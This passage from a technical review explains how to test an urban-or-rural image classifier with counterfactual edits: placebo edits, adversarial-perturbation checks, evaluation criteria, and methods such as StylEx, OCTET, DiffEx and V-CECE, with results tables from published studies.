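The second remedy is a placebo edit, which changes something irrelevant by about as much as the real edit changes the trees. For example, the office could repaint a patch of road as road, using a mask as large as the one for the trees. If removing the trees lowers the score by 0.18 on average and the placebo lowers it by 0.05, about 0.13 of the drop is due to the trees, again assuming that the effects add.

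Dash and colleagues ran a similar test, although they did not call it a placebo. They used a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as attractive or not, and compared their edits with two ordinary changes, flipping the photograph horizontally and brightening it. The net shift in the table is the share of all images whose label changed to "attractive" minus the share whose label changed the other way.

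| Change | Labels changed | Net shift towards "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 7.3% | −0.009 |
| More brightness | 19.2% | −0.001 |
| Bangs added | 10.6% | 0.005 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |

Brightness changed more labels than black hair and pale skin did, but about half of its changes went in each direction, whereas 94% of the changes with black hair and pale skin were to "attractive". Flip rates alone would therefore have made brightness seem more important. An average of signed differences is much less affected by noise that changes labels in both directions.

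The high flip rate for brightness is still a reason to be cautious about single photographs. If a placebo changes the label of one street in five, the office can't say with confidence that trees caused the label of any particular street, even if their average effect is clear.

Flipping and brightening are imperfect placebos because neither uses the generator to change an attribute, so they can't show whether the classifier responds to the generator's texture. Adding bangs is a closer placebo. It changed 10.6% of the labels with almost no net shift, which suggests that this generator's edits did not consistently shift the classifier's labels in one direction. Some of those changes may reflect a real response to bangs.

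Researchers can also measure how realistic the edited images are. *Falcon* (2026) does this for X-ray images, using the distance between two sets of real images as a baseline, which is about the best that edited images could achieve. This distance, computed from a neural network's features, was 4.08 for the real images, 6.72 for edits confined to a mask, and 32.74 for images with the masked area blanked out. Mismatch at the mask's edge was 0.031 for real images, 0.061 for the edits and 0.486 for the blanks. The edits are much better than blank patches, but their edges still show about twice the mismatch of real images. These measurements don't show whether a classifier responds to that mismatch, but the placebo can help to test this.

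### Edits that act as adversarial perturbations

Many image classifiers change their answer after pixel changes too small for a person to see, called adversarial perturbations. If an edit happens to contain one, the rural score may fall even though the trees look the same, and the office will wrongly attribute the drop to vegetation.

The risk that an edited image contains an adversarial perturbation depends on how someone chose the edit. An instruction to remove the trees doesn't depend on the classifier, so the resulting image could contain such a perturbation only by accident. The risk is greater when software uses the classifier's gradient to decide what to change, as searches for a minimal-change counterfactual usually do. Making twenty edited versions of a street image and keeping the one with the largest fall in score is a crude search of the same kind.

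Goldwasser and Hooker search with the gradient but confine the search to a generator's latent space. They repeat the step

z ← z + η∇f(G(z))

where z is the latent code, f is the classifier's score, η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. They call the result, in essence, an adversarial example among realistic images. Every image on the way comes from the generator, so they expect visible, realistic changes instead of invisible noise.

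Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that realism alone is not enough, because a classifier's score can have small irregularities even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change will find them. To test this, they trained a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and checked whether each counterfactual also changed the second network's answer. A change that exploits an irregularity in the classifier's weights should often fail on the second network.

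One study compared four methods of generating counterfactual images, all of which use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic. In one of its experiments, the classifier was trained to recognise smiles on photographs in which a small copyright tag often appeared with a smile.

| Method | Counterfactuals that changed the classifier's answer | Of these, share that also changed the second network's answer |
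|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Smooth counterfactual explorer | 94.0% | 100.0% |

Only about 11 of every 100 DiME attempts worked on both networks, despite the high success rate in the first column. Without the copyright tags, 91% of its successful counterfactuals also worked on the second network, so the size of the problem varies a lot with the task. These results support Bender and colleagues' argument, but they do not cover Goldwasser and Hooker's own method.

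Bender and colleagues' own method, the last in the table, follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, which has fewer small irregularities to exploit. They also tested the method with parts removed, on simple images of a square against a background. Without the diffusion model, the share of counterfactuals that held on the second network fell from 96% to 41%. The search changed the classifier's answer in only 2% of attempts without the smoothing, compared with 100% for the full method.

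Their test may favour their method, because it uses one imitation to guide the search and another to judge the result. A different experiment gives more independent support. A simulated user, who knew that the copyright tag was irrelevant, used the counterfactuals to correct the training data, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. Retraining removed about 70% of the classifier's errors when the counterfactuals came from the new method, 38% when they came from ACE and 3% when they came from DiME.

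The office could train a second classifier on the same photographs and labels, with different starting weights, and run the tree edits through both. If both scores fall by similar amounts, an adversarial perturbation probably isn't the cause. If only the first falls, the office may have found either a perturbation or a real peculiarity of the classifier it uses. The vegetation measurements help distinguish the two. If the score falls sharply but raters see as many trees as before, that is a strong sign that the edit changed something other than the trees.

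### Scenes outside the training images

An edit can produce a scene unlike any in the classifier's training photographs, such as a village in midsummer with no grass. Training did not constrain the score for such a scene, so it could be almost anything, and the error could go either way. But the office can't avoid unusual scenes altogether. A bare village street helps separate the effect of vegetation from that of buildings, which is the purpose of the test, and the classifier may be used on real streets like it in winter or in a dry region. The office can reasonably keep edits that resemble some real street, even if the training photographs contain few of that kind, and discard the rest.

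The generator's training images have gaps too. StyleGAN2 was trained on a set of faces that over-represented white people, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that random codes tended to produce white-looking faces. They could partly correct this by moving the codes towards other faces, but they could not tell in advance which combinations of features the generator could not produce.

Edited images are also less reliable when they involve rare concepts. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) edited small photographs of celebrities and used separate classifiers to check whether each edit had worked. They reported F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. Their best model overall scored 0.95 for edits to gender but only 0.61 for edits to baldness. They attribute the lower score to the rarity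 of bald people in the training data, which could have harmed the classifier that checked for baldness as well as the generator.

The amount of training data seems to matter even more for satellite images. In *Intriguing Property and Counterfactual Explanation of GAN for Remote Sensing Image Generation*, Su, Qiang and colleagues (2023) trained StyleGAN2 on three collections of satellite and aerial images and three of ordinary photographs. They gradually reduced the number of classes or of images per class. The quality of the generated images fell for both kinds of collection, but faster for the images taken from above. The researchers suggest this is because such images cover large areas and contain many kinds of object at once.

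Su and colleagues varied how much data the generator had, but did not compare regions of the world. Their results still give some reason to expect that a generator trained on 50,000 tiles of European towns and 500 of West African villages would produce worse images of the villages.

If the generator adds kerbs and neat façades to its copies of village streets, a street with a rural score of 0.90 might have a reconstruction that scores 0.15. Comparing the edit with the reconstruction removes this shift of 0.75 from the measured effect. But the office would then be measuring the effect of trees on a much more urban street, where the score has little room to fall, so a real dependence on vegetation could look negligible. Using log-odds would partly correct for the lack of room, but the image would still show a more urban street than the original.

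The office should therefore report reconstruction errors and concept effects separately for rural and urban photographs and for each region. Where the reconstructions are poor, it could paste cut-out trees into the original photographs instead, since this does not depend on a generator's training data.

### Published criteria for counterfactual images

Nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment with and without its trees, so there is usually no correct image to compare an edit with. Melistas and colleagues assembled four criteria that don't require one:

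- **Composition** is how well the model returns the original when nobody asks for a change. They run the photograph through the model once, and then ten times in a row, and measure how far the result has drifted.
- **Effectiveness** is whether the requested change happened. A separate classifier, trained on real images, checks each attribute.
- **Realism** is how close the edited images are, as a group, to real ones. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network computes from each group.
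- **Minimality** is whether only the requested attribute changed. Their measure rewards an edited image that has moved clearly away from its old class, but no farther than real images of the new class.

The table shows some results for 64-by-64-pixel photographs of celebrities. The hierarchical autoencoder is a variational autoencoder with several layers of latent codes. Lower scores are better for composition, realism and minimality.

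| Model | Composition, one pass | Effectiveness, age (F1) | Effectiveness, gender (F1) | Realism (FID) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.282 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 59.4 | 0.299 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 0.122 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 35.7 | 0.305 |
| GAN | 0.276 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 27.9 | 0.304 |

The GAN produced the most realistic faces, but it often changed the person's identity and the background. An office that chose its generator by realism alone could get convincing photographs of a different street. The hierarchical autoencoder was best at reproducing the original image and led on most of the benchmark, but it failed when Melistas and colleagues tried it on 256-by-256-pixel images, which are still small for street photographs.

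Composition is just as misleading on its own. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model gets a perfect composition score if it always returns the original image. It also gets a perfect score for reversibility, another common criterion, which measures whether undoing an edit restores the original. Such a model would score poorly on effectiveness, but that measure depends on classifiers that have their own faults, and Melistas and colleagues had to assume that theirs worked.

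These figures are for autoencoders and GANs, and researchers have since applied the criteria to diffusion models. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tests composition by inverting the photograph and regenerating it with no attribute changed. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition, on the grounds that it is ill-defined for models that exaggerate the influence of the prompt, and relies on effectiveness and reversibility. An office that compares published scores for diffusion editors should check which criteria the researchers used.

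Bender and colleagues start from what a person needs from an explanation, and ask for fidelity, understandability and sufficiency. Fidelity includes the test with the second network. For sufficiency, two counterfactuals for the same photograph should reveal different things that the classifier responds to. They measure understandability by sparsity, which is high when one attribute changes a lot and the others hardly change:

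sparsity = 1 − (average change in the other attributes / largest change)

Suppose one of the office's edits changes the share of vegetation in a picture by 20 percentage points and five other measured concepts by an average of 2 points. The sparsity is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. If the average were 12 points, the sparsity would be 0.4, and the office would have good reason to suspect entanglement. In the experiment with the copyright tags, Bender and colleagues' method scored 0.73 and DiME scored 0.04.

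Melistas and colleagues' four criteria evaluate the images without using the classifier that the office wants to test. A set of edits could score well on all four and still contain a faint texture that makes this classifier more likely to label an image rural, so the office needs its placebo edits even with a highly rated generator.

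## How are influential concepts found when nobody has named them?

Removing trees from images can test whether the planning office's classifier relies on vegetation, but it will not reveal whether it also relies on tractors, fence posts or the height of the camera. There are two ways to search for concepts that nobody has suspected. In the first, software looks for small, realistic changes to an image that alter its label, and a person works out what changed. In the second, a person or a language model lists concepts, a generator adds or removes each one, and the classifier scores the resulting images.

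### The smallest change that alters the label

A search that starts from the decision looks for a minimal-change counterfactual, the smallest plausible change to an image that makes the classifier change its label. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX* (2022), express the search as a sum of two terms. With the loss they use, the computer looks for the image x that minimises

−ln p(y | x) + λ d(x, x₀)

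where x₀ is the original photograph, y is the label the search is aiming for, p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to that label, and d is a measure of distance. The first term is small when the classifier is confident of the new label. The second is small when the image has hardly changed, and λ sets how much it counts.

Take the street with a rural score of 0.81 and aim for "urban". The table compares three candidates, with invented distances.

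| Candidate | Rural score | First term | Distance | Total, λ = 0.05 | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.81 | 1.66 | 0 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Trees removed | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 2.08 |
| Trees removed, houses replaced by shops | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 9.05 |

At λ = 0.2, the best candidate is the street without trees. At 0.05, the penalty on distance is so weak that the search rebuilds the street, and at 1.5 it is so strong that the search changes nothing. The office would have to try several values of λ.

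If the computer adjusts the pixels directly, it usually finds an adversarial perturbation, because thousands of invisible changes can alter the label with almost no pixel distance from the original image. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how different two scenes look. Moving a tree half a metre to the left changes many pixels a lot, while faint noise over the whole picture changes each one very little.

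Searching the latent space of a generator G helps with both problems. The computer now minimises

−ln p(y | G(z)) + λ‖z − z₀‖²

where z₀ is the latent code of the original photograph. Every candidate is an image that the generator can draw, and a small step in the code tends to change something visible, such as the colour of the leaves. The generator does not rule out adversarial edits completely, so the office would still need the checks for them.

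Someone has to say what differs between the two resulting pictures, which is difficult if the trees, houses and light have all changed a little.

### StylEx and its ranking of style coordinates

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which changes one image property at a time. StylEx uses StyleGAN2, in which each layer converts the code w into its own list of numbers, the style coordinates. A single coordinate often controls one visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

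An ordinary GAN may not draw the details that matter to a classifier. When the Google team trained one on retina photographs without using the classifier, all the generated retinas looked healthy, so no edit could show what the classifier took as a sign of disease. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the training:

1. An encoder turns a photograph x into a code w.
2. The classifier scores the photograph, and the software attaches its output, C(x), to the code.
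3. The generator converts both into style coordinates and draws a copy, x′.
4. Training rewards copies that look realistic and resemble the original, both in their pixels and in the features that neural networks compute from them.
5. A further term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C(x′) and C(x), penalises copies that the classifier scores differently from the original.

Suppose a street has a rural score of 0.90. If its copy scores 0.88, the penalty in step 5 is about 0.002, but if the copy scores 0.60, the penalty is 0.31. The generator therefore learns to keep whatever the classifier responds to, even if nobody has noticed it.

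A procedure called AttFind then searches the style coordinates. To find what makes the office's classifier answer "urban", it would start from photographs labelled rural:

1. For each photograph, raise and lower each style coordinate in turn, generate the image and record the change in the raw score for "urban".
2. Average the changes over all the photographs. Ignore any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions, because its effect is inconsistent.
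3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the photographs in which this change raised the score by more than a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat with the remaining photographs until none are left or the list is long enough.

Step 4 keeps the list varied. If removing trees accounts for most of the photographs, the next round searches for a coordinate that matters in the others. The list is therefore not a simple ranking by average effect. The third coordinate may have a large effect in a few unusual streets and almost none elsewhere.

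The Google team tested whether people could recognise the top six coordinates for four classifiers. Each participant watched two animations of one coordinate changing, then chose which of two more animations showed the same coordinate. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 96% of the time for a classifier of perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for healthy and sick leaves. Other participants described single coordinates in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, every description shared a word, such as "glasses". These results are good evidence that people could recognise the changes, although faces and pets are easier to describe than streets.

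The team also tested each classifier on 1,000 images to see how often changing up to ten coordinates altered its label. They compared StylEx with AttFind applied to an ordinary GAN, and with an earlier method that selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the two labels.

| Classifier | Coordinates that differ between labels, ordinary GAN | AttFind, ordinary GAN | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
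| Retina disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The first two columns of results again show that coordinates correlated with a label often have little effect on the classifier's score, so it is better to select coordinates by their effect. Including the classifier in the training made almost no difference for faces but a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the relevant details are small.

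The result for cats and dogs may be the most relevant to the office. The team attributes the low figure to the large visual differences between the two animals, and needed 40 coordinates to change the label in 94% of the images. A village and a city centre also differ in many ways, so a short list of coordinates may explain the label only for streets already close to the threshold.

### Searching a street by region or by object

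StylEx was designed for pictures of one thing, such as a face or a leaf, but street scenes contain many. Eskandar and colleagues found no interpretable directions in an ordinary StyleGAN2 trained on pictures of German streets. Two methods developed for driving scenes divide the picture into parts before searching it.

In *STEEX*, a segmentation network assigns every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. An encoder then produces a separate latent code for each class, and the generator draws the scene from the map and the codes. The search for a counterfactual changes the codes but not the map, and the user can restrict it to chosen classes. The office could restrict it to trees to see what kind of tree makes the classifier output "urban". The fixed map prevents new buildings from appearing, which solves one of the main problems with vegetation edits. It also prevents trees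 from disappearing, so the search can show whether the trees' appearance matters but not whether their presence does.

Zemni, Chen and colleagues, in *OCTET* (2023), removed this restriction. Their generator represents a scene as 40 "blobs", which it learns without labels. Each blob has a style code, ψ, and five numbers, φ, for its position, size, proportions and angle. If the size falls to zero or below, the object disappears. The distance from the original is

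Σ (‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ⁰‖₁)

where the sum runs over the blobs, φₖ⁰ and ψₖ⁰ are the original values, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. With absolute changes, altering one number by 1 costs as much as altering ten numbers by 0.1 each. With squared changes, the ten small alterations would cost only a tenth as much, so the search would tend to spread its changes over the whole street. Absolute changes make it more likely that a few objects change clearly.

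Zemni and colleagues also tested whether these images help people find a fault in a classifier. They trained a classifier to decide whether a car could turn right, and arranged the training so that cars on the left also influenced its answer. Twenty people saw photographs, the classifier's decisions and counterfactual images, while another twenty saw only the photographs and decisions. The first group then correctly predicted the classifier's answers to new photographs 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the second. When asked to describe what they had learned about the classifier, 65% of the first group used the word "left", and nobody in the second group did.

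Counting one word is a crude measure, but the difference is large. Seven of the twenty people who saw the counterfactuals still missed the fault, so the office should show its image pairs to several people before deciding that the pairs reveal nothing new.

### Starting from a list of concepts

Methods that search from a vocabulary don't need to name the concepts afterward, because every edit begins with a word. These methods differ mainly in where the words come from.

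LANCE, the caption-based editing method of Prabhu and colleagues, takes the concepts it tests from each photograph's caption. It can change an object, an adjective or the weather. For "a two-lane road with low houses and a row of trees", it might try a dirt road, tall houses or a row of lamp posts. The tests are therefore relevant to each photograph, but the method is unlikely to test something the caption leaves out, such as a telegraph pole.

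*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) relies on the user to list candidate concepts as phrases. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, links each phrase to a change in a StyleGAN's style coordinates. The software then searches for a combination of these changes that alters the classifier's prediction. The method generates its own test images, so the user does not need to collect or label any.

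Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, had a vision-language model write the list. Their method, DiffEx, gives GPT-4 a few images from the domain and asks for concepts arranged from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". A text-guided diffusion editor applies a concept s to N photographs, and the concept's score is

f(s) = (1/N) Σ C(g(xᵢ, s))

where g(xᵢ, s) is the edited version of photograph xᵢ and C is the classifier's score. Testing every concept and combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a form of beam search. It scores the general groups, keeps the best few above a threshold, and tests more specific concepts only within those groups. It keeps a specific concept only if it scores higher than the group it came from.

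This saves time but can miss influential concepts. Suppose the office keeps the best two groups, and the average rural scores are 0.62 for "vegetation", 0.58 for "road surface" and 0.45 for "vehicles", where cars and buses pulled the average down. The search drops vehicles and never tests "tractor", even if adding a tractor would have given 0.80.

Kazimi and colleagues applied DiffEx to a real classifier that labels places as urban or rural. Adding a tractor or a dirt road to an image shifted the classifier's output toward rural. A test that changed only vegetation would have found neither effect. The researchers report average effects for faces, birds, leaves and retinas, but give only example images for places, so it is unclear how large or consistent the tractor's effect is.

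It is also unclear how much else the edits changed. Adding a dirt road, for example, could easily remove a pavement as well. Fifty people rated the edits to faces and birds from 1 to 5 on how well they left everything else alone, and the average was only about 3.2. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that such unintended changes can affect the classifier's score.

In a second study, 35 people chose which of four attributes best explained an edited picture of a bird. They chose correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. But DiffEx's output also included the attribute's name, so the result mainly shows that labels help, not that DiffEx finds more of what a classifier uses.

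### Where people and classifiers change their minds

Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, asked whether the concepts that people consider decisive are also the ones that change a classifier's label. Their vocabulary comes from lists of the objects in each photograph, which human annotators had already made. For the office, the method would work like this:

1. Take a photograph labelled rural and find the urban photograph with the most similar list of objects.
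2. Work out the cheapest set of additions, removals and replacements that turns one list into the other. A replacement costs less if the two words are close together in WordNet, a database of word meanings.
3. Make one of these edits with an inpainting model and run the classifier.
4. Continue until the label changes or no edits remain.

Spanos and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the edits: having a vision-language model choose the next edit for each picture, starting with the edits that mattered most across the dataset, and combining the two.

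The tested classifiers decide whether a car should stop or move. Volunteers looked at the same sequences of edited pictures and marked the point where they thought the answer should change. They also judged whether the final picture had visible faults.

| Classifier | Edits until people changed the label | Edits until the classifier did | Final pictures without visible faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 2.21 | 5.22 | 59.7% |
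| ConvNeXt | 2.27 | 7.35 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 2.66 | 5.96 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 2.25 | 6.31 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.88 | 2.91 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.33 | 2.19 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.37 | 2.50 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 2.69 | 4.33 | 70.0% |

The four conventional image classifiers needed three to five more edits than people did before changing their answers. The Claude models, which date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since had several successors, needed about one or two more than people. In one example, a car blocked the road. People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their answer to "move" after the first edit removed the car. DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits, when the inpainting model had also removed a pavement and a building and left a halo in the picture.

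Spanos and colleagues take this as a sign that conventional classifiers don't reason with the concepts that people use. That is plausible, but each edit also adds faults to the picture. If a classifier changes its answer at the sixth edit, the table doesn't show whether it responded to the objects or to the accumulated faults. The comparison may also favour the Claude models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped plan the edits. The researchers describe their group of volunteers as modest in size.

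For the office, the gap means that a list of concepts that seem sensible to people may be incomplete. If removing every tree, field and barn doesn't change the classifier's prediction, the classifier may be using something that isn't on the list.

The method also identified vegetation as influential, though nobody had singled it out. Removing vegetation was among the edits most often needed to change Claude 3 Haiku's answer from "stop" to "move", along with removing cars, poles and people. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the model wrongly associated roadside vegetation with stopping. But their importance score measures how often an edit occurs, not how much it changes the classifier's answer, so a direct test that changed only the vegetation would be stronger evidence.

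### Building the concepts into the generator

A more recent method builds the vocabulary into the diffusion model itself. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, published in July 2026, add a concept bottleneck to the network that predicts the noise. At this point in the network, the model has to estimate a probability for each named concept, such as "smiling", before it can continue. A user can replace the estimate with 0 or 1. The user's values, c′, then steer the noise prediction in the same way as a caption does:

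ε̂ = (1 + w) ε(c′) − w ε(own estimates)

The researchers used w = 3. At each step, the software also uses a classifier's gradient to find the parts of the picture that matter for the concept. It lets those parts change and pulls the rest back towards the original.

They tested this only on photographs of celebrities. Their flip rate is the share of edited images in which a separate classifier detects the requested concept, so it measures whether the edit worked, not whether some other decision depends on that concept. The comparison method, L-DVCE, steers a diffusion model with an external classifier.

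| Edit | Flip rate, concept bottleneck | Flip rate, L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Add a smile | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Add a beard to a woman | 1.3% | 74.8% |

For smiles, the new method succeeded slightly less often but changed the pixels about 31% less on average. For beards, it almost never made the edit, because bearded women are very rare in the training photographs. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the images stay plausible.

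This would be a serious drawback for the office's purpose. The generator might also fail to draw a village without greenery, and vegetation would then seem to have no effect on the classifier's output.

### What each kind of search can miss

A search that starts from the classifier's decision can find features that have no name. For example, the classifier might respond to a bluish haze over distant fields, or to the way one camera blurs the edges of the picture. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) similarly notes that words can be too ambiguous to specify a visual change in text-guided editing. This kind of search also suits images that most people lack the words to describe. *DiffEx* (2025), a different method from Kazimi and colleagues' despite the name, finds directions in a diffusion model's latent space and ranks them by their effect on the classifier. Its developers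 used it to look for subtle differences between cells.

However, such a search can find only concepts that its generator can depict. It may also find only the easiest way to change the label. If either removing trees or adding a bus stop would be enough to change a street's label from rural to urban, a single minimal-change counterfactual may show only the bus stop.

A vocabulary search gives results that people can understand immediately and test again on other photographs. But it can find only what is on the list, and language models tend to list what people mention. A caption will probably mention the trees but not the camera's height, the time of day or the heavy compression of an old file. Such properties are easy to add by hand, but someone has to think of them first, which the search was meant to make unnecessary.

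The two approaches also need different kinds of access to the classifier. StylEx and OCTET use its gradients, so the office would need the model itself. DiffEx and V-CECE need only its scores or labels, so they would work with a classifier the office rents from a company.

### Running both searches on the office's classifier

For satellite tiles, the office could train StylEx on its own images and classifier, run AttFind in both directions between "rural" and "urban", and keep the top ten coordinates from each. It would then show several people a few image pairs for each coordinate and ask what changed. If most write "fewer trees", the office has a candidate concept. If their answers all differ, the coordinate may combine several properties, or may control one that is hard to describe. For street photographs, the office would do better to follow *OCTET*, searching over all objects first and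 then only over those that seem to matter.

For the vocabulary search, the office could give a vision-language model 50 photographs with each label and ask for concepts that might distinguish them. The office should add concepts that captions rarely mention, such as blur, season and camera height. An inpainting model could then add or remove each object, and ordinary image software could adjust blur and compression. Testing every specific concept would be safer than pruning the list by group, at least if the list has only a few hundred entries.

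Whichever search it uses, the office should search with one half of its photographs, then measure the concept effect of the leading candidates on the other half, with placebo edits for comparison. It should report only the effects from the second half, because a search through many concepts will turn up some that look influential by chance. If the office tests 200 concepts and none has any real effect, about ten will still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the largest effect will look quite convincing.

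## What have such tests shown on images of cities and countryside?

No published study appears to have used an image generator to add or remove vegetation and then measured how an urban-or-rural classifier responded. The planning office therefore has no typical concept effect to compare with its own result, for either street photographs or satellite tiles. Kazimi and colleagues came closest by applying DiffEx to a classifier of urban and rural places, but their examples for that classifier were a tractor and a dirt road, and they gave no average effects. The satellite GANs have directions that reduce vegetation, but nobody seems to have run an urban-or-rural classifier on the resulting images.

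Other studies cover parts of the missing test. Law, Hasegawa and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining holistic image regressors and classifiers in urban analytics with plausible counterfactuals*, added trees to images of London streets, but the model they explained predicts how much of an image trees cover. Tang and Law, in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, used an image editor to add greenery to street photographs and recorded a model's scores for how safe the streets looked. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a classifier can use city and country backgrounds as shortcuts for recognising types of car.

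| Study | What changes in the picture | What the model predicts | Editing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | Trees, buildings or sky | Share of the picture that each covers | Latent code of an autoencoder |
| Tang and Law | Greenery, road markings, litter and others | How safe the street looks | Instruction-based editor |
| Li and colleagues | The whole background, or one object | Urban or country car | Compositing |

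### Trees, buildings and sky in London streets

Law and colleagues used 20,000 Google Street View photographs from Greater London. A segmentation network estimated the share of each photograph that trees, buildings and sky cover, and these shares served as the labels. To add trees to a street, the system works as follows:

1. The encoder of a variational autoencoder turns the photograph into a latent code, z.
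2. A linear regressor, M, predicts the share of trees from z. Buildings and sky have regressors of their own.
3. The computer searches for a new code, z′, that minimises (M(z′) − T)² + λ‖z′ − z‖₁.
4. The autoencoder's generator turns z′ into a picture, and another network, StarGAN v2, sharpens it.

This is the usual search for a minimal change, except that the target is a share of trees, T, instead of a label. Without the second term, asking for more trees might produce a forest instead of the same street with more trees.

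Because M is linear, the best edit is easy to work out. Suppose one number in the code has a weight of 0.02 in M and no other number has a weight above 0.01. Raising the predicted share of trees by 0.10 takes a change of 5 in the first number, or at least 10 in any other, so the best edit changes the first number alone. If that number also affects building height, the buildings will change along with the trees, and nothing in the objective prevents this. In practice, the search may stop before it reaches the best edit and spread the change over several numbers.

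The edits mostly affected sensible parts of the picture. Trees appeared along the sides of the street, buildings gained extra storeys, and sky replaced buildings. But changing one feature could also change others. In one street, trees on the left disappeared as the building target rose, before a new storey appeared on the right. In another example, a vehicle began to vanish as the share of sky increased. Law and colleagues suggest that streets with more sky tend to have fewer buildings and therefore fewer vehicles. Some of the new buildings had no windows, and strong edits distorted the road markings.

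These edits also explain a different kind of model from the office's classifier. M predicts the share of trees, so raising its output is expected to add trees to the image. M also takes the latent code as input rather than the photograph. The search changes that code directly, so M's prediction rises whether or not the finished picture is convincing. The office's classifier takes pixels as input, so its output would depend on the picture itself.

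Law and colleagues note that a user can fit a regressor for a new target, such as house prices, without retraining the rest of the system. The office could fit one to its rural labels, raise the predicted rural score and see whether trees appear in the generated images. This would be an easy first experiment, but it would explain the new regressor, not the classifier the office already uses.

### When a model reads the copy differently from the original

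Law and colleagues also compared M's predictions for the original photographs with its predictions for sharpened reconstructions of them. For trees, the two sets of predictions had an R² of only 0.127, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After they added a sharpened reconstruction of every photograph to the training data and retrained the regressors, the R² for trees rose to 0.780.

| Target | Reconstructions against originals, before | Reconstructions against originals, after | Originals against labels, before | Originals against labels, after |
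|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 0.127 | 0.780 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Buildings | 0.219 | 0.833 | 0.753 | 0.737 |
| Sky | 0.577 | 0.861 | 0.806 | 0.779 |

The last two columns show that training on reconstructions cost little accuracy on real photographs.

The low figure for trees matters because comparing an edit with its reconstruction can't reveal the effect of trees if the model barely distinguishes leafy reconstructions from bare ones. Removing the trees would then change the score little, even if the model responds strongly to trees in real photographs. Before measuring any effect, the office should run its classifier on a few hundred photographs and their reconstructions and check that the scores rise and fall together.

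Retraining suits the office less well than it suited Law and colleagues, because it changes the model being tested. A classifier also trained on reconstructions might rely on different features from the one the office has been using to sort its photographs. If the scores differ greatly, the office should look for a better generator or use an editing method that keeps most of the original pixels. Even the R² of 0.780 applies to unedited reconstructions, and predictions for heavily edited streets could be less consistent.

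### What people recognised in the edited streets

Law and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the changes by giving workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two tasks much like those in the StylEx study: matching edits that show the same change, and naming the change in a few words. Both tasks also had a version that used Grad-CAM heatmaps instead of the edits.

| Target | Matched, edits | Matched, heatmaps | Named, edits | Named, heatmaps |
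|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 69.0% | 49.8% | 82.4% | 59.8% |
| Buildings | 78.7% | 56.8% | 72.3% | 28.0% |
| Sky | 61.8% | 57.1% | 27.1% | 73.1% |
| All | 69.5% | 54.3% | 60.1% | 51.3% |

For trees, the edits were clearly easier to understand than the heatmaps, which participants matched no better than by guessing. The sky edits were much harder to name. Participants often wrote that the street had fewer buildings or fewer trees, or that it was emptier. The study counted these answers as wrong, but they were reasonable, because adding sky to a picture means showing less of something else. Removing trees could cause the same difficulty, since some people the office asks may mention the wall that has appeared instead of the missing trees.

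Participants matched far fewer of these edits than of StylEx's changes to faces, pets and leaves, perhaps because streets contain more objects or this generator was less realistic. Law and colleagues acknowledge the generator's limited realism and suggest that diffusion models could replace it. These tasks measure only whether people can see what an edit changed, not whether a model depends on that change.

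### Adding greenery to streets in five cities

Tang and Law worked with real photographs and a recent instruction-based editor. They chose 50 street scenes, ten each from Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore, and wrote each edit in the form

l = (c, s, d, τ)

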